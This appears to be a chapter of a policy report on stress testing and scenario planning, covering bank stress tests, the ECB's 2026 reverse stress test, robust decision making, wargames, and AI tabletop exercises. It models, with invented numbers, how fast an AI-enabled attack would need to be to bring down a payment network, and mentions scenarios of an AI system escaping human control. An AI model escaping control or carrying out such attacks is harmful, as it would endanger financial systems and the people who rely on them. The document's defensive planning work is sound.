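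Planning around a single worst case can leave a government prepared for the wrong emergency. The public inquiry into Britain's handling of COVID-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for an influenza pandemic instead. It recommended that officials assess a range of scenarios for each risk, and criticised them for focusing on coping with the worst case and paying too little attention to preventing it.

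AI has no reasonable worst case of its own in the 2023 register. Officials list it among the "chronic" risks, long-term problems that build up gradually, and they do not score those for likelihood and impact. In 2025 the government moved such risks into a separate publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. This category is poorly suited to planning for a capability jump, which is sudden by definition. Cyberattacks on infrastructure do have scored scenarios, so planners can allow for AI by making those attacks more likely or more damaging.

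### Tests that missed the next crisis

Several financial stress tests have reassured supervisors shortly before a crisis. One of the earliest tests written into law applied to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages. A 1992 act required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, to test whether they could survive ten years of severe mortgage losses and large interest rate moves. The losses had to match the worst that any connected area with at least 5 percent of the American population had suffered for two years or more. This must have looked cautious, since it applied one region's worst losses to the whole country.

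Both companies still met the test's capital requirement in early 2008, but the government took control of them that September and eventually gave them about $190 billion. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, a 2015 paper by Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, found that the regulator never re-estimated its model while the rule was in force, even as mortgage lending changed, and that the scenario for house prices was too mild. Each fault led the regulator to underestimate losses by a large amount. A harsher scenario alone would therefore not have fixed the test, because the model would still have predicted too few defaults for a given fall in prices.

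Tests outside the United States had the same problem. In *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, a 2012 review of tests of whole banking systems, Claudio Borio, Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements knew of none before 2008 that had detected the growing weaknesses. They argued that the results had given policymakers a false sense of security. One reason is that analysts start from current conditions, and rapid lending and high asset prices make banks look strong just before a crisis. The models are also fitted to calm periods. The economists concluded that such tests work poorly as early warnings but can be effective once a crisis has begun.

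European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed seven, with a combined capital shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. Four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, mainly because of its banks, and in March 2011 its central bank found that four of them required another €24 billion. Eight of 90 banks failed the next European test, in July 2011. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed with a capital ratio of 10.4 percent in the adverse scenario, against a threshold of 5 percent, but governments had to break it up that October.

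In these tests the boundary was partly political. The 2010 scenario reduced the value of Greek five-year bonds by about 23 percent, but only for bonds that banks held for trading. Banks did not have to assume losses on bonds they planned to keep until repayment, because EU governments insisted that no member would default. In March 2012 private investors accepted a cut of more than half in the face value of their Greek bonds. Many people had considered a default likely, but it was awkward for an official body to publish a scenario containing one. An AI scenario could face the same difficulty if it assumed the failure of a company or safeguard that the government had publicly endorsed.

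Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after a sharp rise in interest rates, a shock that the recession approach tends to exclude. The bank had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. The Fed had raised its main rate from near zero to more than 4.5 percent in less than a year. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Short-term rates were close to zero in the Fed's severely adverse scenarios for 2021, 2022 and 2023, since rates usually fall in a recession. The Bank of England, by contrast, published a scenario in September 2022 in which its main rate rose to 6 percent.

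A better American scenario would not have saved the bank by itself, because the bank had grown so quickly that the Fed did not plan to include it in the test until 2024. But a better one might have drawn attention to similar holdings at other banks. Short-term rates fall almost to zero again in the 2026 scenario.

The 2009 American stress test is usually counted as a success, because it told investors how much capital each large bank needed and the government promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise from markets. The Federal Reserve now uses it as a warning against mild scenarios. It gives the scenario's peak unemployment rate as 8.9 percent, whereas the actual rate reached 10 percent in October 2009. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because 8.9 percent was the scenario's average for 2009 in the assumptions regulators published at the time, and its average for 2010 was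 10.3 percent. The actual averages were 9.3 and 9.6 percent, so the scenario was too mild in the first year and slightly too harsh in the second.

Getting a variable wrong does not always matter. The pandemic pushed American unemployment to nearly 15 percent in April 2020, far above the peak in any Fed scenario, yet the large banks came through well. Government payments to households and businesses prevented most of the loan losses that would normally follow. These cases can't show how often stress tests fail, because researchers have more reason to study a test that missed a crisis than one that preceded a quiet year. But they suggest that designers should examine the loss model and the politics of a scenario as carefully as the size of the shock.

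### Pressure from banks and their critics

American banks have a direct financial interest in the severity of the scenario. The Fed uses the test to set each bank's stress capital buffer, an amount of capital that the bank must hold above the minimum:

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest capital ratio in the scenario + four quarters of planned dividends,

with dividends also measured as a share of risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank's ratio falls from 12 to 9 percent and its dividends are worth 0.5 percent. Its buffer is then 3.5 percent. If a harsher scenario took the ratio down to 8 percent, the buffer would be 4.5 percent, and a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would need another $10 billion of capital.

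Banks object that this gives officials too much power to raise requirements by choosing a more severe scenario. Plaintiffs in a 2024 lawsuit complained that the Fed's opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust results (Hintze, 2026). When the Fed published its proposed 2026 scenarios, six trade associations responded in a joint letter. They welcomed the chance to comment (SIFMA, *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios Improve Transparency, But Leave Key Questions*, 2025), but called parts of the scenarios too severe. *Associations Ask Fed to Recalibrate "Overly Severe" 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* quotes their request for "risks that firms may plausibly face". The associations also complained that officials' remaining discretion could make public comment pointless.

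The associations have a fair point about consistency. If two officials could look at the same economy and choose very different scenarios, a bank's requirement would depend on who was in charge. But if "plausibly" means that a scenario must resemble past recessions, the standard rules out most AI shocks before anyone has examined the evidence for them. The Federal Reserve argues that scenarios should be severe because losses take unexpected forms. It also concedes a drawback. Some research finds that small and young businesses received less credit where tested banks had a large market share, though other studies find that businesses largely replaced the loans from other sources.

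The 2026 results gave critics reason to think the test was too easy. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since the Fed reformed the system in 2020. In *Stress testing the stress tests*, Vigna (2026) wondered whether the tests were stressful enough. A high pass rate does not show whether the test was too easy, because it could mean that banks are strong, the scenario is mild, or banks have learned what the Fed tests.

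On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised its reforms. The board approved them by six votes to one, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The fullest account, by 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes these main changes:

- The Fed will invite public comment every year on its scenarios and on any major change to its models.
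- From 2028, it will base a bank's buffer on the average of its last two annual results, provided the bank took part in both.
- Banks with large trading businesses will face two sudden market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

The Fed expects the changes to cut the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

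Averaging would also weaken the initial response to a new risk. If the Fed added an AI shock that raised a bank's result by 2 percentage points, the buffer would rise by 1 point in the first year. It would reach the full 2 points a year later if the shock stayed in the scenario and nothing else changed. This protects banks from an official's short-lived concern, but it also delays protection against a sudden risk.

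The public comment period adds another delay. Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve Requests Comment on Proposal to Enhance the Transparency* describes a timetable, proposed in 2025, under which the Fed would publish each year's scenarios by October 15, allow at least 30 days for comment and finish them by February 15. Under that timetable, the proposed 2027 scenarios were due before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, both in November. It is unclear whether the proposed scenarios mention AI. Officials can revise them before February, but they would have to decide whether a major addition needs a new round of comment.

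Michael Barr, the Fed governor who cast the only vote against the reforms, said that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. He had earlier warned, in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), that publishing the models and scenarios would let banks game the test and provide "illusory comfort". In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep buffers at their existing levels instead of updating them with that year's results. Barr dissented, saying in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026) that the comment process was already causing the tests to stagnate. The mortgage regulator's unchanged model is a precedent for such stagnation.

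A bank can game the test without breaking any rule. If its managers know that interest rates will fall in every scenario, they can buy long-term bonds, which gain value when rates fall. The bank then looks safer in the test but is more exposed to a rise in rates. The 2025 proposal would make last-minute changes harder by testing banks on their September 30 balance sheets, about two weeks before the scenarios are due. It would do little about slower changes, because banks can study the guides for years.

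The Federal Reserve admits that banks may adjust their holdings in ways that reduce their requirements by more than their risk. It expects severe scenarios and the remaining flexibility in the guides to limit the problem. Supporters of the reforms also argue that outsiders can find errors in a published model, and that banks plan better when they understand their requirements. Senator Elizabeth Warren rejected the case for predictability in remarks reported by Banking Dive: "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide." She is right that banks should not be certain of the shocks, but a bank can know how the Fed will calculate its buffer without knowing which shock the Fed will choose.

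Barr's alternative would no longer tie capital levels to the test results, according to Bloomberg's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, similarly wants supervisors to use the test flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups behind the lawsuit, replied that Barr's approach would conflict with the law and abandon the Fed's progress on transparency.

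There is a strong case for separating AI scenarios from the scenario that sets capital. Officials could try an unfamiliar scenario, such as an AI boom with job losses and rising interest rates, without first proving that it justifies billions of dollars of extra capital. Banks would have less reason to dispute every assumption, though they might take the exercise less seriously. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the recession scenario for setting capital, run a separate AI scenario, and require each bank to fix any serious weakness it finds.

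## Working backwards from failure

A supervisor who runs a separate AI scenario still has to choose a shock, and may leave out the one that matters. A reverse stress test postpones that choice, because the analyst starts from the damage:

1. Choose a level of damage that would count as failure, such as a payment network stopping for a day.
2. Search for events that would cause at least that much damage, without yet rejecting any as far-fetched.
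3. Decide which of those events are credible enough to prepare for.

Starting from failure makes it harder to dismiss an event before anyone has examined its effects. Supervisors have recommended this method since the financial crisis. In its 2009 principles, the Basel Committee asked banks to identify scenarios that could threaten their survival and so "uncover hidden risks and interactions among risks" (quoted in Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026, *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*).

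### The ECB's test of 110 banks

In November 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) said that geopolitical tensions, technological disruption and other pressures had made the likelihood of extreme, low-probability events "unprecedentedly high". It planned a reverse stress test because such risks are hard to predict, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The ECB (2025) announced on December 12 that each of 110 banks would have to find geopolitical events that would lower its CET1 capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points.

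This ratio is a bank's highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, in which risky loans count more heavily than safe ones. A bank with €15 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 15 percent, so a loss of €3 billion would lower it to 12 percent. If the crisis also made the bank's loans riskier and raised its risk-weighted assets to €105 billion, a loss of €2.4 billion would lower the ratio to the same level, since 12.6 ÷ 105 is also 12 percent.

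The ECB based the figure of 300 basis points on past falls in bank capital. According to its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), over the past 15 to 20 years, the median fall in years when a national banking sector in the EU lost capital was around 225 to 250 basis points. The ECB set its figure a little higher and called it "conservative but not excessively severe". About a fifth of the banks chose a higher target. Van Wiggen (2026) adds in *How do you break a bank?* that the rules for calculating capital ratios changed a great deal over that period, so old and new falls are only roughly comparable.

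Banks could name up to five trigger events. They could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide support they had not already approved. Banks also had to estimate the effect on their liquidity (their ability to meet payments as they fall due) and say how they would respond.

The most common triggers included military conflict, disrupted supply chains, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks. Many banks described further escalation of the war in Ukraine, a breakdown in trade between China and the United States, or tensions around Taiwan. About a quarter named conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf.

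Cyberattacks were the risk in the exercise most similar to an AI shock. 86 banks named them when asked separately about operational problems, and 57 ranked them first. The ECB left such operational risks out of the 300-point target, so a bank could meet the target without estimating what an attack on its own systems would cost. Some banks did include attacks on outside infrastructure that left their borrowers unable to repay.

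The ECB found that most banks could connect a geopolitical event to their losses in a sensible way. The failures are more instructive for anyone designing an AI scenario:

- **Stories and numbers that did not match.** Some banks' loan losses moved in unexpected directions, even falling under stress. Others produced simulations with no clear connection to the loans most exposed to geopolitical trouble.
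- **Capital losses without a cash shortage.** Several banks lost the required capital but projected little strain on their liquidity. In past crises the two have usually gone together, because depositors and lenders pull back from a weakened bank.
- **Optimistic responses.** Some banks expected to keep expanding during the crisis. Forty percent planned to sell portfolios of assets, which is much harder when many other banks are trying to sell at the same time.

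The ECB told banks to use several scenarios, model their exposures in more detail, connect capital losses to liquidity, and check that their planned responses would work in a crisis affecting everyone. The ECB (2026) said the results would not change its capital guidance, so banks had less reason to argue for a mild scenario than they do in the American test. Poor work could still count against a bank in its supervisory review.

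### Tariffs and the Strait of Hormuz

In late February 2026, less than three months after the ECB announced the test, war in Iran and the closure of the strait threatened a global energy shock. Central Banking's *Crisis?* reports that ECB officials felt vindicated. The original version of the article, on the news site Risk.net, found that some of the banks had focused mainly on tariffs (Pielichata, 2026).

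The United States had announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, and markets had swung violently. A bank looking for a geopolitical event that could cost it 3 points of capital had a vivid recent example, and the method did not require it to look further. Fixing the damage in advance had stopped banks from choosing a shock that was too small, but they still chose the cause by their own sense of what was plausible.

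The quarter of banks that named the Middle East may also look more far-sighted than they were. The ECB's final count does not distinguish scenarios written before the strait closed from any that banks added or revised afterwards. FIS, a financial technology company, openly made such a revision to its paper *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks*, adding two geopolitical scenarios because the strait had effectively closed.

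Leaving out Hormuz may have been reasonable. The ECB asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, not the most likely one, and a bank that lends mainly to exporters may be more exposed to tariffs. Preparing for tariffs would also help in an energy crisis to the extent that both hurt the same borrowers. It would help less if the bank had assumed that interest rates would fall in a trade slump, and rates instead rose because energy prices pushed up inflation. This supports the ECB's advice to use several scenarios.

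### Searching thousands of futures

A committee can think of perhaps a few dozen events. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed robust decision making, which uses a computer to search much more widely. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, presents it as a way to handle long-term problems where experts cannot agree on the probabilities.

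The analysts begin with a plan, such as a set of rules for running a reservoir, and a model of how it would perform. They run the model thousands of times under different combinations of assumptions and mark every run in which the plan fails. They then use an algorithm to look for a short description of the conditions that the failures share, a step called scenario discovery. Planners can use the description to improve the plan, and the analysts then test it again.

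In *Thinking inside the box* (2010), Benjamin Bryant and Lempert judge such a description partly by its coverage (the share of all failures that it includes) and its density (the share of the runs it includes that are failures). Suppose the plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and the algorithm picks out a set of conditions that holds in 180 runs, of which 150 are failures. Coverage is 150 ÷ 200, or 75 percent, and density is 150 ÷ 180, or 83 percent. The description must also be simple enough for people to use, and a rule with twelve conditions might be too complex even if it fit the failures perfectly.

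David Groves, Jordan Fischbach and colleagues applied the method to the Colorado River in *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (2013). They examined how the existing system would perform in more than 23,000 futures with different river flows, demands for water and reservoir rules. For the level of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir in the United States, two conditions described the danger well: a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year, and an eight-year drought in which the average fell below 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.)

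The first threshold was close to the river's average flow over the previous century, so a drought did not have to be extraordinary to cause trouble. Bradley Udall and Jonathan Overpeck reported in 2017 that flows from 2000 to 2014 averaged roughly 12.3 million acre-feet, 19 percent below the 1906–1999 average. Water managers could compare the river's flow with two numbers instead of arguing about whether a severe drought was plausible.

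Analysts use judgement in this method, mostly when choosing which variables to include and how far each can range. The share of runs that fail is not the probability that the plan will fail, because analysts usually spread the runs across the whole range to avoid missing anything. A plan that fails in 30 percent of runs may have a much smaller or larger chance of failing in reality.

### How fast an attack on payments would have to be

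Planners can analyze the AI attack on a payment network the same way, starting from the damage and working back to the capability needed to cause it. The numbers here are invented to show the method.

Suppose that 100 banks of equal size run payment software from the same supplier, and that the payment system fails if 30 of them are offline at once. The supplier publishes a fix for a serious flaw. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old software with the new, so they and the banks both start work that day. The banks all need 10 days to test and install the fix. The attackers need E days to build a working attack, which leaves them 10 − E days to use it.

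A bank that goes offline needs five days to recover. Attackers who keep going for longer than that gain nothing, because the first banks come back as new ones go down. To have 30 offline at once, they must therefore hit

banks per day = 30 ÷ (10 − E or 5, whichever is smaller).

Attackers could instead break into one bank after another, wait, and shut them all down at once. Recovery time would then no longer limit them, and they would need to break into only 30 ÷ (10 − E) banks a day.

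| Days to build the attack | Days left before the fix | Banks per day, if each goes offline immediately | Banks per day, if attackers wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 3.8 |

Waiting works for intruders who are already inside because installing the fix does not remove them, but the delay gives the banks more time to notice them.

The next question is what could supply that speed. Suppose an attack on one bank takes ten steps, the attackers get one try at each bank, and they strike immediately. They need to succeed in at least 30 of 100 tries. If every step is equally hard, they must get each one right about 89 percent of the time, since 0.89 to the tenth power is about 0.3. They must also make all 100 tries in five days, or 20 a day.

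An AI could therefore break the system if it could turn a published fix into a working attack within five days, attempt attacks on 20 banks a day and get each step right 89 percent of the time. If a human team needed five days for each bank, a criminal group would need 100 skilled teams to do the same, and few groups could hire that many. With AI, they could run copies instead. The danger might therefore be that AI makes skilled work cheaper, rather than that it can do something no human attacker can.

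Planners can now test how far present systems are from that level. An AI that gets each step right 80 percent of the time would succeed in about 11 percent of its tries. If the recent trend would take it from 80 to 89 percent in four months, the attack belongs in this year's plan even without a capability jump. If the trend would take three years, only a jump could get it there sooner, and planners can say how large that jump would have to be. Threat-led tests, in which skilled testers attack live systems, can provide some of the evidence.

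An average success rate can mislead when all the banks run the same software, because an attack that works on one may work on nearly all. In the extreme case, an 11 percent success rate would mean an 11 percent chance of losing all 100 banks and an 89 percent chance of losing none. The average loss would still be 11 banks, as it would if each attack succeeded or failed independently, but the whole system would fail about one time in nine. Planners should therefore find out how similar the banks' systems are before treating a low success rate as reassuring.

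The calculation also helps them compare defences. If the attackers need two days to build the attack and strike immediately, they must hit 6 banks a day. Cutting the time to install the fix from ten days to four would raise that to 15, and so would cutting the recovery time from five days to two. If the attackers wait, faster recovery doesn't change the required rate, but faster installation raises it from 3.8 banks a day to 15. Dividing the banks evenly between two suppliers would force attackers with a flaw in one supplier's software to bring down 30 of 50 banks instead of 30 of 100, which requires about 95 percent reliability on each step. All these defences help less if the attackers find the flaw weeks before the supplier does, and a careful planner would also run that case.

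### If anything can be broken

Someone can always imagine an event bad enough to break any system. A large asteroid would stop the payment network, but a bank would learn nothing useful from including it in a test. If the search in the second step will always succeed, critics can argue that a reverse stress test only delays the argument about plausibility. The example of the banks that concentrated on tariffs gives this objection some support.

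One reply is to look for the smallest shock that causes the damage. Hurlin and colleagues propose a formal version for geopolitical risk. Their method finds the most probable scenario that would push a bank's capital ratio below a threshold, rather than the worst loss within a fixed distance from normal conditions. If the factors follow a normal distribution, this scenario is the failure with the shortest Mahalanobis distance from the baseline. Every bank has such a point, but the distance varies. With two factors, outcomes at least 2 units away happen about 13.5 percent of the time, while those at least 6 units away happen about once in 66 million.

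These percentages overstate the chance that the bank fails, because they include equally unusual outcomes that would do it no harm. If a straight line separates safe outcomes from failures and its nearest point is 2 units away, the chance of failure is only 2.3 percent. A bank would also need to correct the paper's threshold before using it for the ECB's exercise. Hurlin and colleagues lower the starting ratio by 3 percent, not by 3 percentage points, so a bank that starts at 15 percent would count as failing at 14.55 percent instead of 12 percent.

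The most probable failure can be the wrong one to prepare for if another is almost as likely. The paper therefore also collects every damaging scenario that is nearly as likely, even if its causes are completely different. A bank that had done this might have kept both tariffs and an energy shock on its list. AI has too little history for planners to estimate the distribution, so they have to use a distance they can measure directly, such as the gap between 80 and 89 percent reliability in the payment example.

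If a bank would need a shock "beyond what is statistically plausible" to lose 3 points of capital, it may be very safe, but the ECB warns against assuming so because the bank's models may respond too little to bad conditions. The models used by the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had this problem, so a reverse test would have overstated how far house prices had to fall before the two companies failed.

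Outside opinion could help with the final choice. *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, a comment article on Risk.net, argues that only a market could determine what insurance against such losses should cost, and that no such market exists. Such a market would at least make people back their views with money, but it would not settle the choice for AI, because traders' estimates can move as abruptly as they did on the P versus NP problem after the Riemann proof.

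Planners often do not need to agree on which event is most plausible, and this is the best answer to the objection. Installing fixes faster would protect the payment system against a hostile government, an unusually good human team, and criminals with a stolen AI model. If a defence is cheap and helps against all of them, planners can adopt it while still arguing about the probabilities. The argument about plausibility matters more when a defence is expensive and useful against only one event. An example is a complete second payment network that banks would use only if an AI attack disabled the first.

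## Wargames and tabletop exercises

The payment example assumed that banks would take a fixed ten days to install a fix and five days to recover from an attack. In reality, both times would depend on people's decisions. A bank might hold back the fix for fear of breaking its own software, or a regulator might keep a network closed after it was safe to reopen. Planners run exercises to find out how people make such decisions under pressure. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk their way through a scripted crisis that the organisers reveal in stages. A wargame also has at least one opponent who chooses their own moves, so the organisers can't script the whole crisis.

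### How an exercise is built

An exercise on the payment attack might go through these stages:

1. **Objectives.** The sponsor, usually the organisation that pays, decides what it wants to learn. It might ask whether the banks and their regulator can agree within four hours to disconnect an infected bank.
2. **Scenario.** Designers write a starting situation and a timeline of events that will force that decision.
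3. **Injects.** During the exercise, the organisers introduce new events. At 9:00 two banks report that payments have stopped. At 9:40 their software supplier offers a fix that it has barely tested. At 10:30 a newspaper asks whether a stolen AI model is behind the attack.
4. **Control.** A control team delivers the injects and plays everyone who is not in the room, such as ministers, journalists and customers.
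5. **Adjudication.** Umpires decide what happens when participants act. They may follow fixed rules, use a computer model, throw dice or rely on their own judgement.
6. **Review.** Participants and observers discuss what went wrong, and the organisers write a report with recommendations.

The sponsor makes the first decision about plausibility by approving or rejecting the scenario. Sponsors sometimes reject a scenario because it would distract from the exercise's objectives, not because it is unlikely. If nobody records the reason, people may later assume that the sponsor thought the event impossible.

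Umpires redraw the plausibility boundary each time they rule on an outcome. Suppose they think the attackers have a one-in-ten chance of defeating the backup payment system. If they roll a ten-sided die to decide, the failure will not occur in about nine exercises out of ten. The chance that it will not occur in any of three exercises is 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). Umpires who want to study the failure should therefore impose it. But they must record that they did so, or readers of the exercise report may take the failure as evidence that the backup is weak.

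Players can also reject a scenario by refusing to engage with it, which wargamers call "fighting the scenario". A banker who spends the exercise arguing that no AI could break into the network doesn't practise responding to a break-in. The objection may still be correct, so the control team should ask which link the banker doubts (the gain, access, use or damage), record the answer for the review, and ask everyone to continue as if the event had happened.

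### Midway, the Pentagon and Millennium Challenge

Japan's navy rehearsed its attack on Midway Atoll aboard the battleship *Yamato* in May 1942. *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan* (1955), by Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, describes the games, which Okumiya helped umpire. When American bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers in the game, Okumiya threw dice and ruled that nine bombs had hit, sinking *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the games, cut the hits to three. That saved *Akagi*, and *Kaga* returned in a later game about the invasion of Fiji and New Caledonia.

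Ugaki's ruling was closer than the dice to what happened in the real battle a month later, although in the popular version the umpires cheated and so missed a warning of the defeat. The bombers based on Midway did not hit a single Japanese carrier, and planes from American carriers destroyed all four.

Fuchida and Okumiya also record a more serious failure. During the games, someone asked what the Japanese carriers would do if American carriers appeared on their flank while their planes were attacking Midway. The staff officer's answer was so vague that there seemed to be no plan, and Ugaki, the officer accused of suppressing bad news, told the staff to give the danger more thought. The scenario that later destroyed the fleet had come up in the games, but nobody changed the plan in response. Historians treat Fuchida's memories of the battle with caution, but this story is more credible because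 it reflects badly on his own side.

Before September 2001, planners of an American military exercise considered a scenario in which a hijacked airliner crashes into the Pentagon. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) explains that they dropped the idea early, partly because it would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea, and partly because it seemed "too unrealistic".

The proposed scenario differed from the September 11 attacks in important ways, although some accounts treat it as proof that the military foresaw them and ignored the danger. According to the Commission, the imagined plane came from overseas, and planners had assumed that they would have time to identify such a plane and send up fighters. All four planes hijacked on September 11 were on domestic flights. Playing the scenario might have helped officials practise running the armed forces without the Pentagon,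 but it would probably not have taught anyone how to stop the attacks. The Commission also found that nobody had based the idea on intelligence about a real plot. Planners had good reason to leave it out of an exercise about Korea, provided that someone then put it into another exercise.

The US military spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that used computer simulation and live troops to test new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He expected an American attack and struck first with missiles and small boats, sinking much of the simulated fleet, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers then restored the ships and continued the exercise.

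The restart is the most famous part of the story but the easiest to defend, because thousands of troops had gathered for three weeks of trials and most would have had nothing to do if the exercise had ended at the start. The later restrictions did more harm. According to Micah Zenko's *Red Team* (2015), Van Riper's side was ordered to leave its air defences exposed and not to attack arriving American troops. Van Riper gave up his command in protest. The military later admitted in its own report that "the end state was scripted", so the exercise could not show that the new methods would work against an opponent who was free to resist.

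The sinking happened in a single run of a simulation. It shows that Van Riper found a way to win under those rules, and that someone should have examined whether it would work at sea. It doesn't prove that a weaker country could destroy an American fleet, though people also cite it as proof of that. If a bank's defenders lose to an imagined AI on the first morning of an exercise, the organisers can restart it for the same good reason, but they should keep the first result in the report and investigate it before the next exercise.

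### Warnings that changed little

An exercise can closely resemble a later disaster without improving the response to it. From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises with federal agencies, 12 states, local health departments and hospitals. In the scenario, tourists returning from China bring home a new influenza virus that makes 110 million Americans ill and kills 586,000. A draft report from October 2019, obtained by *The New York Times*, described confusion over which agency was in charge, too little money, and shortages of protective equipment that could not quickly be made domestically. All these problems reappeared with COVID-19 a few months later.

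The organisers chose influenza, for which the United States had a vaccine industry and antiviral drugs, so it is an exaggeration to say that the exercise predicted COVID-19. The draft report also came only about three months before the first confirmed American case, which was too little time to build mask factories. The better criticism is that some of these weaknesses were old. The government had handed out most of the national stockpile's high-grade masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had never fully replaced them.

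Lack of time is a weaker excuse for Greater Manchester Police, which had a year to act on the lessons of Winchester Accord, a terrorism exercise it held in May 2016. During the exercise, the duty officer in charge was overloaded and did not keep the fire and ambulance services properly informed. A year later, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and the officer in the same role was also overwhelmed. The public inquiry concluded in 2022 that the police had failed to act on the lessons of the exercise.

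In both cases the organisers included the right kind of event within the plausibility boundary but still did not benefit. A review is therefore worth little unless it assigns each weakness to a named person with a deadline and a budget, and the next exercise tests whether that person has fixed it.

### Exercises that assume a jump in AI

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and AI companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu. They compete to develop what the designers call radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

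Players in nearly every game stole AI model weights or technical secrets. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner. When one side was clearly losing the race, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Governments tended to react slowly, and agreements to slow AI development were hard to trust because players often deceived one another.

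The jump in this game is a premise. Players explore a world where progress continues at its recent pace or speeds up, and the organisers do not estimate how likely that is. The game is designed to be about a race, and one of its stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it is unsurprising that races appear. The frequent thefts are somewhat more informative, because players had other ways to compete and still chose to steal. But this evidence is second-hand, from structured interviews with the three lead facilitators. All three said the games had made them more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

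The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, assumes a much more specific jump. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), AI advances from outperforming the best human programmers to superintelligence in about a year, because AI takes over the research that improves AI. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing the scenario, and has since used it as a starting point for more. Players take roles such as the US president, the head of the leading AI company, China's leadership and the AI systems themselves.

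The group justified its jump more openly than most by publishing forecasts of when each stage would arrive and how much AI would speed up research. Readers can dispute each number, and many have. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI's help, is consistent with the early stages but is weak evidence for the later ones, in which research goes tens of times faster. The exercises cannot supply the missing evidence. Early games helped shape the scenario and later games start from it, so agreement between the games and the scenario is not independent confirmation.

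RAND has run its own exercises on advanced AI, under the name Infinite Potential. In one, *Robot Insurgency* (2025), players acted as senior American officials during a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks whose source was unclear. Their aims depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign government, a criminal group or an AI system that had escaped human control. Planners can use this finding even if they doubt that an AI system could escape human control, because officials would face the same uncertainty in the first hours of an attack by human hackers with good AI tools.

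In all these games, a person can play a rival government reasonably well, but nobody can play an AI that plans better than they do. This limit matters more as the assumed jump gets larger. The umpires have to invent the AI's moves or decide how well it succeeds, so the exercise shows how people respond to an imagined AI. This is a reason to use such games to study the officials and technical tests to estimate what the AI could do.

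### What financial authorities rehearsed in 2026

Financial authorities have mostly avoided arguing about whether a sudden AI capability jump is plausible by starting their exercises from harm that such a jump could cause. In May 2026 the G7 countries simulated a large cyberattack on all seven at once. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities practised coordinating their response. The US Treasury (2026) described the exercise as a test of improvements that the group had identified in earlier exercises, and did not mention any advance in AI.

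In October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced joint G7 exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited in Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026). The ministers' communiqué was vaguer. In the passage quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, the ministers reported discussing how frontier models affect cyber risk and how to strengthen their collective preparation. Officials had not set a date for the exercises, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

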